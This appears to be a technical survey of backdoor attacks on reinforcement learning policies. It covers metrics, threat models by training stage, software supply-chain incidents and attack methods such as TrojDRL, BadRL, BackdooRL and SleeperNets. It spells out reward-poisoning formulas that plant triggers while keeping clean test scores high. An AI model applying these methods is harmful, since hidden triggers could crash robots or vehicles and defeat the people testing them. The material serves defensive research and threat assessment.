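# Backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning policies: how access during fine-tuning and during full training changes the threat

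## What a backdoored policy is and how it is measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot or a car, tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a policy that appears only when the agent observes a trigger, which may be a pattern in its sensor readings or something another agent does. Without the trigger, the policy performs its intended task.

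Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were among the first to show that neural-network policies can carry backdoors, using agents that play Atari games. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, later ran a multi-year programme on such attacks. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), who summarise the programme in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe backdoors as dormant during normal testing and active once a specific trigger appears. This dormancy is the main difficulty in deciding whether a policy is fit to deploy.

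### How reward changes a policy

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Papers usually report an episode's score as the undiscounted sum of its rewards. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from observation $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$.

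Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, call one of the most widely used algorithms, shows how rewards turn into behaviour. The current policy acts for a while, and the software records every observation, action and reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each observation. Subtracting that estimate from the return that actually followed gives the advantage $A$, a measure of how much better the action did than the policy's average from that point. The update then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

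$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

which raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can shift those probabilities. Then the policy acts again, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps.

This rule depends only on the recorded observations, actions and rewards, not on the task itself. If an adversary alters a small part of the record so that one action looks well rewarded whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) is present, the update strengthens the link between the trigger and that action, along with the legitimate links. The action the adversary wants in response to the trigger is called the target action.

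### What separates a backdoor from other attacks

Kiourti and colleagues give a definition in three parts. Write $R(\pi, E)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $E$. Let $\pi^*$ be a normally trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ the backdoored one, and $\tilde E$ the same environment with the trigger present. The adversary wants:

$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, E)| < \epsilon_1$$

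$$R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, \tilde E) \ \text{ as large as possible}$$

$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\pi^*, \tilde E)| < \epsilon_2$$

A backdoored policy performs normally without the trigger and badly with it, while the trigger barely affects a clean policy.

The first condition excludes poisoning that simply makes a policy worse. Such an attack also corrupts rewards or recorded experience, but the damage shows up everywhere, including in an ordinary test. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) states the condition more strictly, using the value function. It requires the average absolute gap between $V_{\tilde\pi}(s)$ and $V_{\pi^*}(s)$ over ordinary states to be as small as possible, so that a loss in one state cannot cancel a gain in another.

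The third condition excludes adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that fool even a clean policy, one trained without tampering. An experimenter can check whether a trigger works this way by showing it to a clean policy. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) did this in *BAFFLE* and found that their triggers had only minor effects on clean agents, so they could attribute most of the poisoned agents' lost performance to the backdoor.

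Reese and colleagues report that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning shortcuts from training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A tester who finds a pattern that triggers bad behaviour has therefore not yet shown that anyone tampered with the policy. Whether someone did may matter little for the decision to deploy, since an adversary could exploit either kind of flaw, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to trust the supplier's next policy.

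### One action or a whole behaviour

Researchers distinguish action-level backdoors, which tie the trigger to one chosen action, from policy-level backdoors, which tie it to a whole course of bad behaviour. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a self-driving car. An action-level backdoor makes the car turn sharply at a moment the adversary picks, while a policy-level backdoor makes it head for a hospital instead of a school, by any route.

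Gong and colleagues' policy-level attack targets offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without interacting with the environment. The attack has no single target action to count, so they measure how much the return falls when the trigger appears. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps cut performance by 47.4%, whereas spreading roughly the same number of triggered steps across the episode cut it by 20.1%.

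An action-level backdoor controls one action at a time, but an adversary who can present the trigger repeatedly can use it to cause a long failure. The adversary can also change the goal later, without retraining, by changing when the trigger appears, whereas a policy-level backdoor keeps the goal chosen when it was planted.

### Triggers outside and inside normal operation

Triggers also differ in whether the unmodified environment can produce them, which matters for testing. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) calls a trigger "simple" if the environment cannot produce it and "in-distribution" if it can. In the paper's modified version of the Atari game Boxing, one simple trigger is a greyed-out top left corner of the screen. In Breakout, an in-distribution trigger could be the ball having a particular position, speed and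 direction at once.

Their main demonstration uses a small grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava with a gap in it crosses the grid, and an extra line of three lava squares appears in varying positions. The trigger is a legitimate observation in which the extra line forms a cross or a T with the river, and the backdoored agent walks into that shape. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

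A trigger from outside $\Omega$ never appears in an unmodified test environment, but an input filter could detect it as abnormal. An in-distribution trigger may appear in testing by chance, but nothing about it is abnormal. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesize that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods typically look for anomalies, but they did not test this.

Many triggers fall in between. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their proofs that triggered observations never overlap with normal ones, but they note that attacks can still work in practice if the overlap is rare.

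### Attack success rate, clean performance and poisoning rate

Three quantities recur throughout the literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger appearances at which the policy takes the target action. For $N$ appearances, with $\delta(s_i)$ the observation after the trigger goes in and $a^\dagger$ the target action,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde\pi(\delta(s_i)) = a^\dagger\big]$$

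where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, an exact match is unlikely, and papers accept any action within a set tolerance of the target.

The success rate should be compared with a baseline, because a policy that picks at random among four actions will take the target action 25% of the time. Kiourti and colleagues therefore counted how often a normally trained model took the same action. They also reported the time to failure, which is the number of consecutive observations that had to carry the trigger before the agent lost a life in the game.

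Clean performance describes how well the policy does its proper task when no trigger is present. Ma and colleagues rescale the average score $\bar G$ between a lower reference $B_l$, the expected score of a random policy, and an upper one $B_u$, the task's target score. They cut off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clean performance} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\bar G - B_l}{B_u - B_l},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

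Other papers divide by a different quantity or do not divide at all. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on offline reinforcement learning, uses the raw average reward. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which attacks policies built like language models, uses different formulas from those above for both measures.

| Work | Clean performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Score rescaled from random policy (0) to target score (1) | Share of trigger appearances that yield the target action |
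| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Same rescaling, but the lower reference can be the lowest possible score | Same |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Return divided by an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100% | Probability of the target action with the trigger on every observation of an episode |
| Dai and colleagues | Return divided by the clean policy's return | Share of 100 episodes, with one triggered step each, in which every component of the action is within tolerance |

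These choices affect the measured performance. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, and the target score is 475. Suppose a clean policy lasts 500 steps and a backdoored one lasts 475. The backdoored policy scores a perfect 1 on the rescaled measure and 0.95 on the ratio. The ratio would fail on a task such as Pendulum, where scores are negative, so a policy with twice the clean policy's penalty would score 2, or 100% after capping. A clean performance figure is hard to interpret without its reference, and figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

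The poisoning rate is the share of training experience that the adversary alters:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{altered units of experience}}{\text{all units of experience}}$$

Poisoning rates are hard to compare across papers because they count different units. Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%. Ma and colleagues capped the rate at 0.4% in all their 2026 experiments. Dai and colleagues report 0.3%, but of whole trajectories (recorded episodes), each of which contains many steps. Gong and colleagues used 10% of an offline dataset. For the Boxing agents, Ashcraft and Karra ran two triggered environments alongside eight clean ones, so a fifth of the environments were triggered. Only part of the spread in these rates reflects how efficient the attacks are.

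### A lander that passes its test

Lunar Lander is a simulated task in which the agent must land a small craft gently between two flags. The agent can do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire one of two side engines. In a study that compares attacks at different stages of training, Ma and colleagues planted backdoors whose target action was to fire the main engine. The trigger was a false angle reading of 3.14 radians, which would mean the craft was upside down. This reading is possible, but a competent policy would almost never encounter it in normal flight.

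Without the trigger, the policy averaged 244.13 points per episode. With the backdoor active, it fired the main engine continuously and crashed the craft quickly, and its average fell to −882.97, far below the −175.10 average of a policy that chooses actions at random. In the same study, the triggered Pendulum policy did only about as badly as random play, scoring −1,379.11 compared with −1,410.43.

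Now suppose a tester runs the lander through ordinary episodes and accepts any policy that averages at least 200. The backdoored policy passes comfortably. With 200 as the target score, its rescaled clean performance comes to 419.23 / 375.10, or about 1.12, which the formula cuts to a perfect 1. If a fraction $p$ of the test episodes happened to contain the trigger throughout, the expected average would be

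$$(1-p)\times 244.13 + p \times (-882.97) = 244.13 - 1127.10\,p$$

When the trigger never occurs in testing, $p$ is zero, and running more episodes only gives a more precise estimate of the average, 244. If the trigger does occur, the average stays above 200 until $p$ reaches about 3.9%. With three fully triggered episodes in a hundred, the average would be near 210, still high enough to pass, though anyone reading the individual scores would notice three at around −880.

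The first of the three conditions requires a backdoored policy's expected score on clean episodes to be within $\epsilon_1$ of an honest policy's.

Watching the policy's ordinary behaviour may not help much either. In experiments by Ma and colleagues (2025), a backdoored lander scored 238.46 with the backdoor inactive and −859.24 with it active. Over 10,000 time steps, clean policies and backdoored policies with the backdoor inactive encountered nearly identical situations, plots of their neurons' activity were indistinguishable, and animations of them looked alike. These comparisons were made by eye, so a statistical test on the same data might still find a difference.

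## Establishing who could have changed the policy, and at what stage

If ordinary test runs cannot distinguish a backdoored policy from a clean one, an assessor needs to know the policy's history. Security engineers record this history in a threat model, which lists who could have tampered with the policy, at what stage, and what each of them could see and change. A threat model helps the assessor identify which checks might find tampering, but it does not imply that any occurred.

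### The stages a policy passes through

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) divides the making of a policy into stages, following a software security framework called SLSA. Practitioners start with source code, and often a checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights), from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. They add components such as a learning library, a simulator and the buffer that stores the agent's experience. A company engineer, a pseudonymous contributor or a commercial training service may assemble these parts. The build stage is the training run. Packaging turns the weights into a file for distribution. In deployment, the policy is used and sometimes updated further.

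The point of infection is the earliest compromised stage. If a tampered library plants a backdoor during training, the point of infection is when the library entered the project, not the training run. A team that tries to remove the backdoor by retraining with the same library may reintroduce it.

A component can be a trained network. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the adversary supplies a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The victim then uses it to train or guide a controller. The adversary controls only the world model's weights and loses access once the model is released. The victim never handles any data containing the trigger, so an assessor who listed only code and datasets would miss this route of attack.

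### What an adversary can read and write

For each party at each stage, the assessor asks which of the observations, actions, rewards, stored experience and weights that party could read, and which it could write.

An attacker may be able to change some of the training data without being able to read all of it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious simulator developer can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. Many robotics simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, receive an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. The developer can therefore change only what the agent observes and what its actions do. Earlier attacks relied on write access to the rewards to reinforce the target action, and some also used read access to learn which actions had gone well.

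Adversaries can also have "inner-loop" or "outer-loop" access. An inner-loop adversary must alter each step as it happens, without knowing what will follow. An outer-loop adversary edits stored episodes after they finish, so it can see the whole episode, but this often requires malware with direct access to the training machine's memory.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary with even narrower access, who supplies only a ready-made opponent for the victim to train against. The opponent reads its own view of the game and makes legal moves. By contrast, Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier attack, BackdooRL, assumes that the victim hands all of its training to the adversary.

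| Adversary's position | Can read | Can write | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of an opponent agent | Its own view of the game | Its own moves | Liu and colleagues |
| Simulator developer | The victim's actions and the simulated state | Observations and the effects of actions | Rathbun and colleagues, 2026 |
| Author of the experience buffer | Observations, actions and rewards | The stored copies that the policy learns from | Vyas and colleagues, 2025 |
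| Supplier of a recorded dataset | The dataset | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Gong and colleagues |
| Whoever runs the training | Everything | Everything | BackdooRL |
| Holder of a finished policy | The weights, and the policy's behaviour in a private copy of the task | The weights | Dai and colleagues |

An assessor should not clear a party merely because it had no access to rewards. The simulator attack is a counterexample to the 2026 claim by Ma and colleagues that planting a backdoor requires the ability to alter both observations and rewards. So is the attack by Dai and colleagues on policies built like language models, where changing the rewards made almost no difference.

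Liu and colleagues object that the access most earlier papers assume would make an attack unnecessary, since someone who can rewrite a victim's rewards already controls the victim. This objection is persuasive for an adversary who wants to do damage immediately, but weaker for one whose access will end before the policy goes into use, because the backdoor stays in the weights. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of a malicious insider who adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that it ignores stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. The threat model should include attackers with this much access, but usually only a few people have it, and the assessor can name them.

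Someone must also be able to present the trigger after deployment. Dai and colleagues assume an adversary who can alter the policy's observations, which for a robot might mean hacking a sensor or just placing an object in view. The person who presents the trigger doesn't have to be the one who planted the backdoor.

### Three published classifications

Ma and colleagues sort attacks by when the adversary acts. In TM-Scratch, the adversary plants the backdoor while the provider is training the policy from random initial weights. In TM-Post, the adversary downloads a finished policy, trains it further and republishes it. They extend TM-Post to any change made to a trained policy before deployment, whether by a hosting service, someone who fine-tunes or repackages it, or the original provider, so the adversary need not be an outsider.

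Dai and colleagues sort attacks into three periods. Their "pre-training" attack poisons a dataset before the policy's training begins (in work on language models, "pre-training" means the first stage of training itself). Their "during-training" attack manipulates the training loop, and their "post-training" attack modifies a finished policy. Vyas and colleagues instead classify attacks by where the adversary broke in.

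The table lines up the schemes. Where a paper does not discuss a case, the entry follows from its definitions.

| Attack | Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Dai and colleagues | Vyas and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a dataset before training | No clear place | Pre-training | No clear place |
| Full-training attack: interfering while the policy trains from random weights | TM-Scratch | During-training | Build |
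| Component attack: tampering with software used in that training | TM-Scratch | During-training | Component |
| Fine-tuning attack: training a finished policy further to add a backdoor | TM-Post | Post-training | Source or packaging |
| Weight-editing attack: changing a finished policy's parameters directly | TM-Post | Post-training | Source or packaging |

Most of the disagreement arises because one scheme sorts attacks by time and another by place. Vyas and colleagues built a malicious experience buffer, which enters a project before training and takes effect during training. They class it as a component attack, while *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, lists it as "post-training". A threat model avoids this confusion if it records separately where the adversary got in and whether the policy was untrained or already competent when it learned the backdoor.

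### Whose fine-tuning, and how much of the training

"Fine-tuning" can refer to three events. An adversary may fine-tune a finished policy to add a backdoor and then redistribute it, which is the fine-tuning attack in the table. An adversary may instead poison the data or environment that the owner uses for fine-tuning. Or the owner may use clean data to fine-tune a policy that already contains a backdoor. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) test the last two situations separately for agents built on language models in *Malice in Agentland*, and the distinction applies equally to a robot's policy.

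An adversary who does the fine-tuning chooses the data, the training objective and the number of steps, and can test the result before releasing it. One who poisons the owner's fine-tuning typically controls a small share of the experience and may never learn whether the attack worked, and the owner has the poisoned records. When the owner unknowingly starts from a backdoored policy, the fine-tuning records are clean, so inspecting them won't reveal the backdoor. The threat then depends on whether the backdoor survives the owner's training.

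Published threat models do not always match the experiments. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a "training-time" adversary who can only insert visual triggers into a small fraction of the training data. However, they first train a clean navigation policy and then fine-tune it for 200 iterations, using each step's advantage to choose which steps to poison and adding an objective for the target action. Someone who could only insert triggers into another team's data could not select steps this way or change the training objective. The experiment is therefore evidence about an adversary who runs the fine-tuning.

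"Full training" has a similar problem, because the term specifies when the adversary acts but not how much the adversary controls. It covers both a simulator developer, who influences someone else's run without knowing the task, the rewards or the outcome, and a training contractor, who can run the whole job several times and deliver whichever policy best hides its backdoor. TM-Scratch falls between these cases. Its provider and adversary are different people, but the attacks that Ma and colleagues run under that heading alter observations, rewards and actions in the training record. A success rate measured with that much access may overstate what a simulator developer could achieve with the same method.

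### What the defender holds

The defender's evidence also depends on the route. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis describe an end user who has only the trained network, including its weights, and an unmodified copy of the environment. The user, who might own a self-driving car, lacks the resources to retrain the policy and does not know whether a trigger exists.

If someone attacks a public policy by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, the publisher's site may still have a clean original. Comparing the original with the suspect copy shows whether anyone changed the weights, but not why, since legitimate fine-tuning changes them too. If the publisher planted the backdoor, there is no clean original to compare with.

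Whoever ran the training has logs, but their value depends on where the software recorded them. If the experience buffer is malicious, a log copied from it contains the altered rewards, and an engineer would need a second copy taken before the rewards reached the buffer. An audit of rewards would also miss the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, because the victim's code calculates every reward correctly from what happened in the simulation. That attack leaves traces in the observations and in moments when the robot did not do what the policy commanded.

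A clean environment is not always available. A team that trains and tests in the same downloaded simulator has one only if nobody has tampered with the simulator. If the policy was trained on a private task, the seller may give the buyer only the weights and no environment.

### How realistic each route is

Attackers have repeatedly compromised software that machine-learning teams use. Between December 25 and 30, 2022, Linux users who installed the experimental "nightly" version of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, received a malicious package if they used pip, the standard installer. According to PyTorch, someone had uploaded the package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the same name as one of PyTorch's own packages, torchtriton, and pip gave PyPI precedence. When a program imported the malicious package, the package uploaded system information, login keys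 and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, was split between the public code repository and the release archives. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the line that activated it was only in the release archives, so a reviewer who read the repository would have missed it. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test files. Freund thought the person who committed the code was probably involved, rather than just the victim of a break-in. Similarly, the file a customer receives can differ from the weights a training run produced.

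More cases followed in 2026. PyPI (2026) reported that attackers had put credential-stealing code into two established packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, whereas most malware on the index comes in newly created packages. Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using stolen GitHub access tokens. The OSV advisory *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) describes malicious code in released versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework that many teams use to run training. A team that carefully chose well-known software could still have installed any of these compromised packages.

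Sites that host models have had similar trouble. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release that came with a file that installed information-stealing software. It showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. In November, the firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on the site and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Another firm, Protect AI, flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or roughly 1.3%, according to The Next Web (2026), but these issues are not confirmed attacks.

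The documented attacks did harm through ordinary malicious code or instructions attached to a model, not through behaviour a policy had learned. No public report appears to describe a backdoored reinforcement learning policy found in real use. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton and xz as evidence that their buffer attack is feasible, but acknowledge that backdoors in reinforcement learning components "remain unexplored".

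This absence has at least two explanations. Stolen credentials are useful straight away, whereas a backdoor in a policy is useful only if the adversary knows roughly where the policy will run and can present the trigger there, so few criminals may find it worthwhile. Such attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Scanners search model files for malicious code, and a policy that learned its backdoor from altered rewards contains none. Freund began investigating xz because logins had become slow (a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3). A backdoored network does as much arithmetic as a clean one of the same size, so it would cause no such delay.

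Given the incidents, it is realistic to assume that an attacker could get write access to a training machine or a model file. They are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would use that access to plant a backdoor in a policy, so an assessor has to judge that by considering who would gain from controlling the particular robot, vehicle or trading system.

### A robot navigation policy

Suppose a warehouse operator downloads a navigation policy for a small wheeled robot. The operator's engineers fine-tune it in a downloaded simulator, using their own reward code, and a contractor then converts it to run on the robot's computer. The robot resembles the TurtleBot3 that Huang and colleagues used. The policy takes a camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner, and outputs movement commands.

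The table shows what each party could write. The first four columns cover experience used in training, except in the last row, which covers the robot in operation.

| Party | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Stored experience | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original publisher, in the first training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who re-uploaded the policy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
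| Simulator developer | Yes | Their effects | No | Indirectly | Through training only |
| Author of the training library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In-house engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversion contractor | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Visitor to the warehouse | Part of the camera image | No | No | No | No |

The re-uploader and the contractor have no access to the operator's training, but either could fine-tune the policy privately and control everything in that run. The simulator row applies only if the simulator runs in isolation. If it shares a process with the training code, its developer could change as much as the training library's author could.

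The visitor cannot plant a backdoor but may be able to activate one. Huang and colleagues printed their trigger as a small patch and laid it on the floor, where the camera would see it but it would not affect the laser readings. In their tests on the physical robot, the backdoored policy performed the target behaviour, such as turning or driving towards an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials with the patch.

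The operator can compare the download with the publisher's own copy, which would expose a re-uploader but not a dishonest publisher. The in-house logs might reveal an engineer who altered rewards, but they would not help detect a backdoor that came with the download. Running the policy in a second, unrelated simulator would at least prevent the first simulator's developer from controlling the test. Dai and colleagues also describe a layered attack, in which an adversary plants one backdoor during training and another afterwards, so finding one culprit does not rule out the other parties.

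The contractor is the easiest party to check, provided the operator kept the fine-tuned file. If the conversion is repeatable, the operator can run it again in-house, with the same tools and settings, and check that the two converted files are identical. Comparing the fine-tuned file with the converted one is less useful, because conversion often rounds the weights, which makes the files differ even if the contractor is honest. Comparing success rates is also unreliable. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the clean policy reached its goal in 91.1% of runs and the backdoored one in 89.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 3,500 runs of each version, and conversion alone might still explain the gap.

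## What an adversary can plant while a policy is trained from scratch

Full-training attacks differ mainly in how much of the victim's training the adversary controls. Researchers have built working attacks for adversaries ranging from a contractor who runs the entire training process to a supplier of a practice opponent. Comparing these attacks from most access to least shows which kinds of access an adversary needs and which only make the attack easier.

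### Full control of training

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the victim either outsources training to a malicious developer or downloads a policy from one. The victim can inspect the program around the network but cannot find a backdoor in the weights. The backdoored policies control simulated robots that compete in two-player games. The trigger is something the opponent does, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the robot's sensors.

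The developer first trains a policy to lose quickly, by reversing the sign of the game's rewards and adding a penalty $c < 0$ for every time step. The losing policy maximises

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t (c - r_t)$$

Losing quickly matters because the trigger is brief and the victim's memory of it fades. The resulting policies lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a policy that did nothing.

Next, the developer writes a program that plays well until the opponent shows the trigger, then switches to the losing policy. Anyone who read this program would notice the switch, so the developer records the program's games and trains a single network to imitate them. The network is an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. The recordings leave out the switch, so the network must learn to recognise the trigger from its own observations. Because imitation uses no rewards, a developer with full control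 can plant any behaviour that a program can demonstrate and a network can copy.

In the main tests the trigger was standing still. The victim's win rates were as follows.

| Game | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
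| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, it did so without causing more defeats. The victim lost 20.8% of games instead of 52.2%, because 69.3% ended in ties. The backdoored Sumo policy was noticeably worse even without the trigger.

The attack also used a lot of poisoned data. In the four-legged Run to Goal, the triggered victim won 44.2% of games at a poisoning rate of 10% and 26.0% at a rate of 40%. Many attacks with far less access report stronger results, probably because they attempt something easier. BackdooRL's victim must remember a brief trigger and then behave badly for dozens of steps, whereas most later attacks need only one action while the trigger is in view.

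### Fixed bonuses and penalties

An adversary with malware on the training machine has less control. The victim chooses the algorithm and runs it, but the adversary can alter observations and rewards before the policy learns from them. In TrojDRL, an attack by Kiourti and colleagues, the adversary inserts the trigger into a few observations and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. A stronger version also overrides the agent's action. The ordinary policy update then trains the agent to associate the trigger with the target action, so the adversary does not need to understand the task.

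Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, alter fewer steps by choosing them more carefully. A wrong move at the start of a game of Breakout, for example, may do no harm, so poisoning that moment is wasteful. For each candidate observation they estimate an attack value:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays optimally afterwards. The attack value is therefore the damage the target action would do in that state. The adversary poisons only the observations where this value is highest. Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger's appearance so that learning the backdoor pushes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game.

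BadRL reached a 100% attack success rate on Pong, Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders by altering only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. In the same comparison, TrojDRL reached 99.4% on Pong but only 16% to 35% on the other three games. After training, showing BadRL's trigger on 0.5% to 4.9% of observations removed 76% to 100% of the victim's performance.

Poisoning so little of the training data requires more access. The adversary needs a simulator of the clean task to estimate $Q^*$, and the strongest version of the attack overrides the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues call their adversary "black-box" because it does not know the victim's learning algorithm. But Rathbun and colleagues point out in their SleeperNets paper that tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's network. When they tested BadRL on Q*bert with a hand-made trigger, its success rate was 47.2%, even at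 a poisoning rate of 0.03%, fifteen times what Cui and colleagues had used. Differences between the two implementations may explain part of the gap.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

TrojDRL and BadRL use a fixed reward of $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. Rathbun and colleagues use two small examples to prove that no fixed $c$ works for every task.

In the first example, an agent at a state called Start can take the target action $a^\dagger$, which ends the episode, or an alternative $a_1$. The alternative leads to a state called Survive, where the agent collects $c$ at every step from then on. Suppose the trigger is present at Start. The target action earns $c$ and nothing more. The alternative earns the penalty $-c$ immediately, followed by a stream of later rewards:

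$$Q(\delta(\text{Start}), a^\dagger) = c$$

$$Q(\delta(\text{Start}), a_1) = -c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = -c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

The alternative is worth more than the target action when $\gamma/(1-\gamma) > 2$, which means $\gamma > 2/3$. Rathbun and colleagues give the threshold as $\gamma > 0.5$, because the sum in their proof begins one step early, with an undiscounted $c$. Training commonly uses a discount factor near 0.99, which is above both thresholds. At 0.99, the alternative is worth $98c$ and the target action only $c$, so an agent that learns well will ignore the trigger.

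Raising $c$ makes no difference in this example, because $c$ cancels out of the comparison. In a real task the environment's own rewards stay the same size, so an adversary may succeed by choosing a bonus large enough to outweigh them. The second example shows what can go wrong then. An agent can take a fast route to a finish worth $c$, through one intermediate state, or a slow route through two. With poisoning rate $\beta$, each intermediate state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$ and then pays a bonus of $c$:

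$$Q(\text{Start}, \text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c$$

$$Q(\text{Start}, \text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

The slow route is better whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ is the poisoning rate. When $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds for any poisoning rate above 1%. The agent then learns to take the slow route even when no trigger is present, and an ordinary test would reveal the lower score.

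The driving game Car Racing shows the same tension. With 0.5% of observations poisoned and a bonus of $c = 5$, TrojDRL without action changes had a success rate of 18.1%, and the policy kept 96.2% of its normal return. Doubling the bonus raised the success rate to 73.0% but cut the return to 26.6% of normal. Both figures are averages of three training runs that varied widely.

### Rewards that cancel the future

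The fixed bonus fails in the first example because the agent also cares about what happens later. SleeperNets removes that concern. When the agent acts on a triggered observation and moves on to the next observation $s'$, the adversary replaces the reward with

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value the policy can expect from $s'$ onwards. The worth of any action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

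$$Q(\delta(s), a) = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s') = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\dagger]$$

The adversary subtracts the discounted value of future rewards, so the target action has a value of exactly 1 and every other action has a value of exactly 0, whatever the task or discount factor. At Start, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards after $a_1$ have a discounted value of $99c$. The adversary subtracts all of it, which leaves $a_1$ with a value of 0.

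A second correction protects clean performance. When the agent moves from a clean observation to a triggered one, $\delta(s')$, the adversary changes the reward for that step to

$$r' = r - \gamma V(\delta(s')) + \gamma V(s')$$

Adding the discounted value of the triggered observation gives $r + \gamma V(s')$, the same value the step would have had without the trigger. The agent then gains nothing by seeking out or avoiding places where triggers appear, so it no longer has a reason to take the detour in the second example.

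Two theorems follow. By the first, a policy is optimal on triggered observations if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. By the second, a policy is optimal on clean observations in the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A better learning algorithm therefore doesn't protect the victim, because the closer training comes to the best policy for the altered task, the closer it comes to a policy that performs the original task optimally and always takes the target action when the trigger is present.

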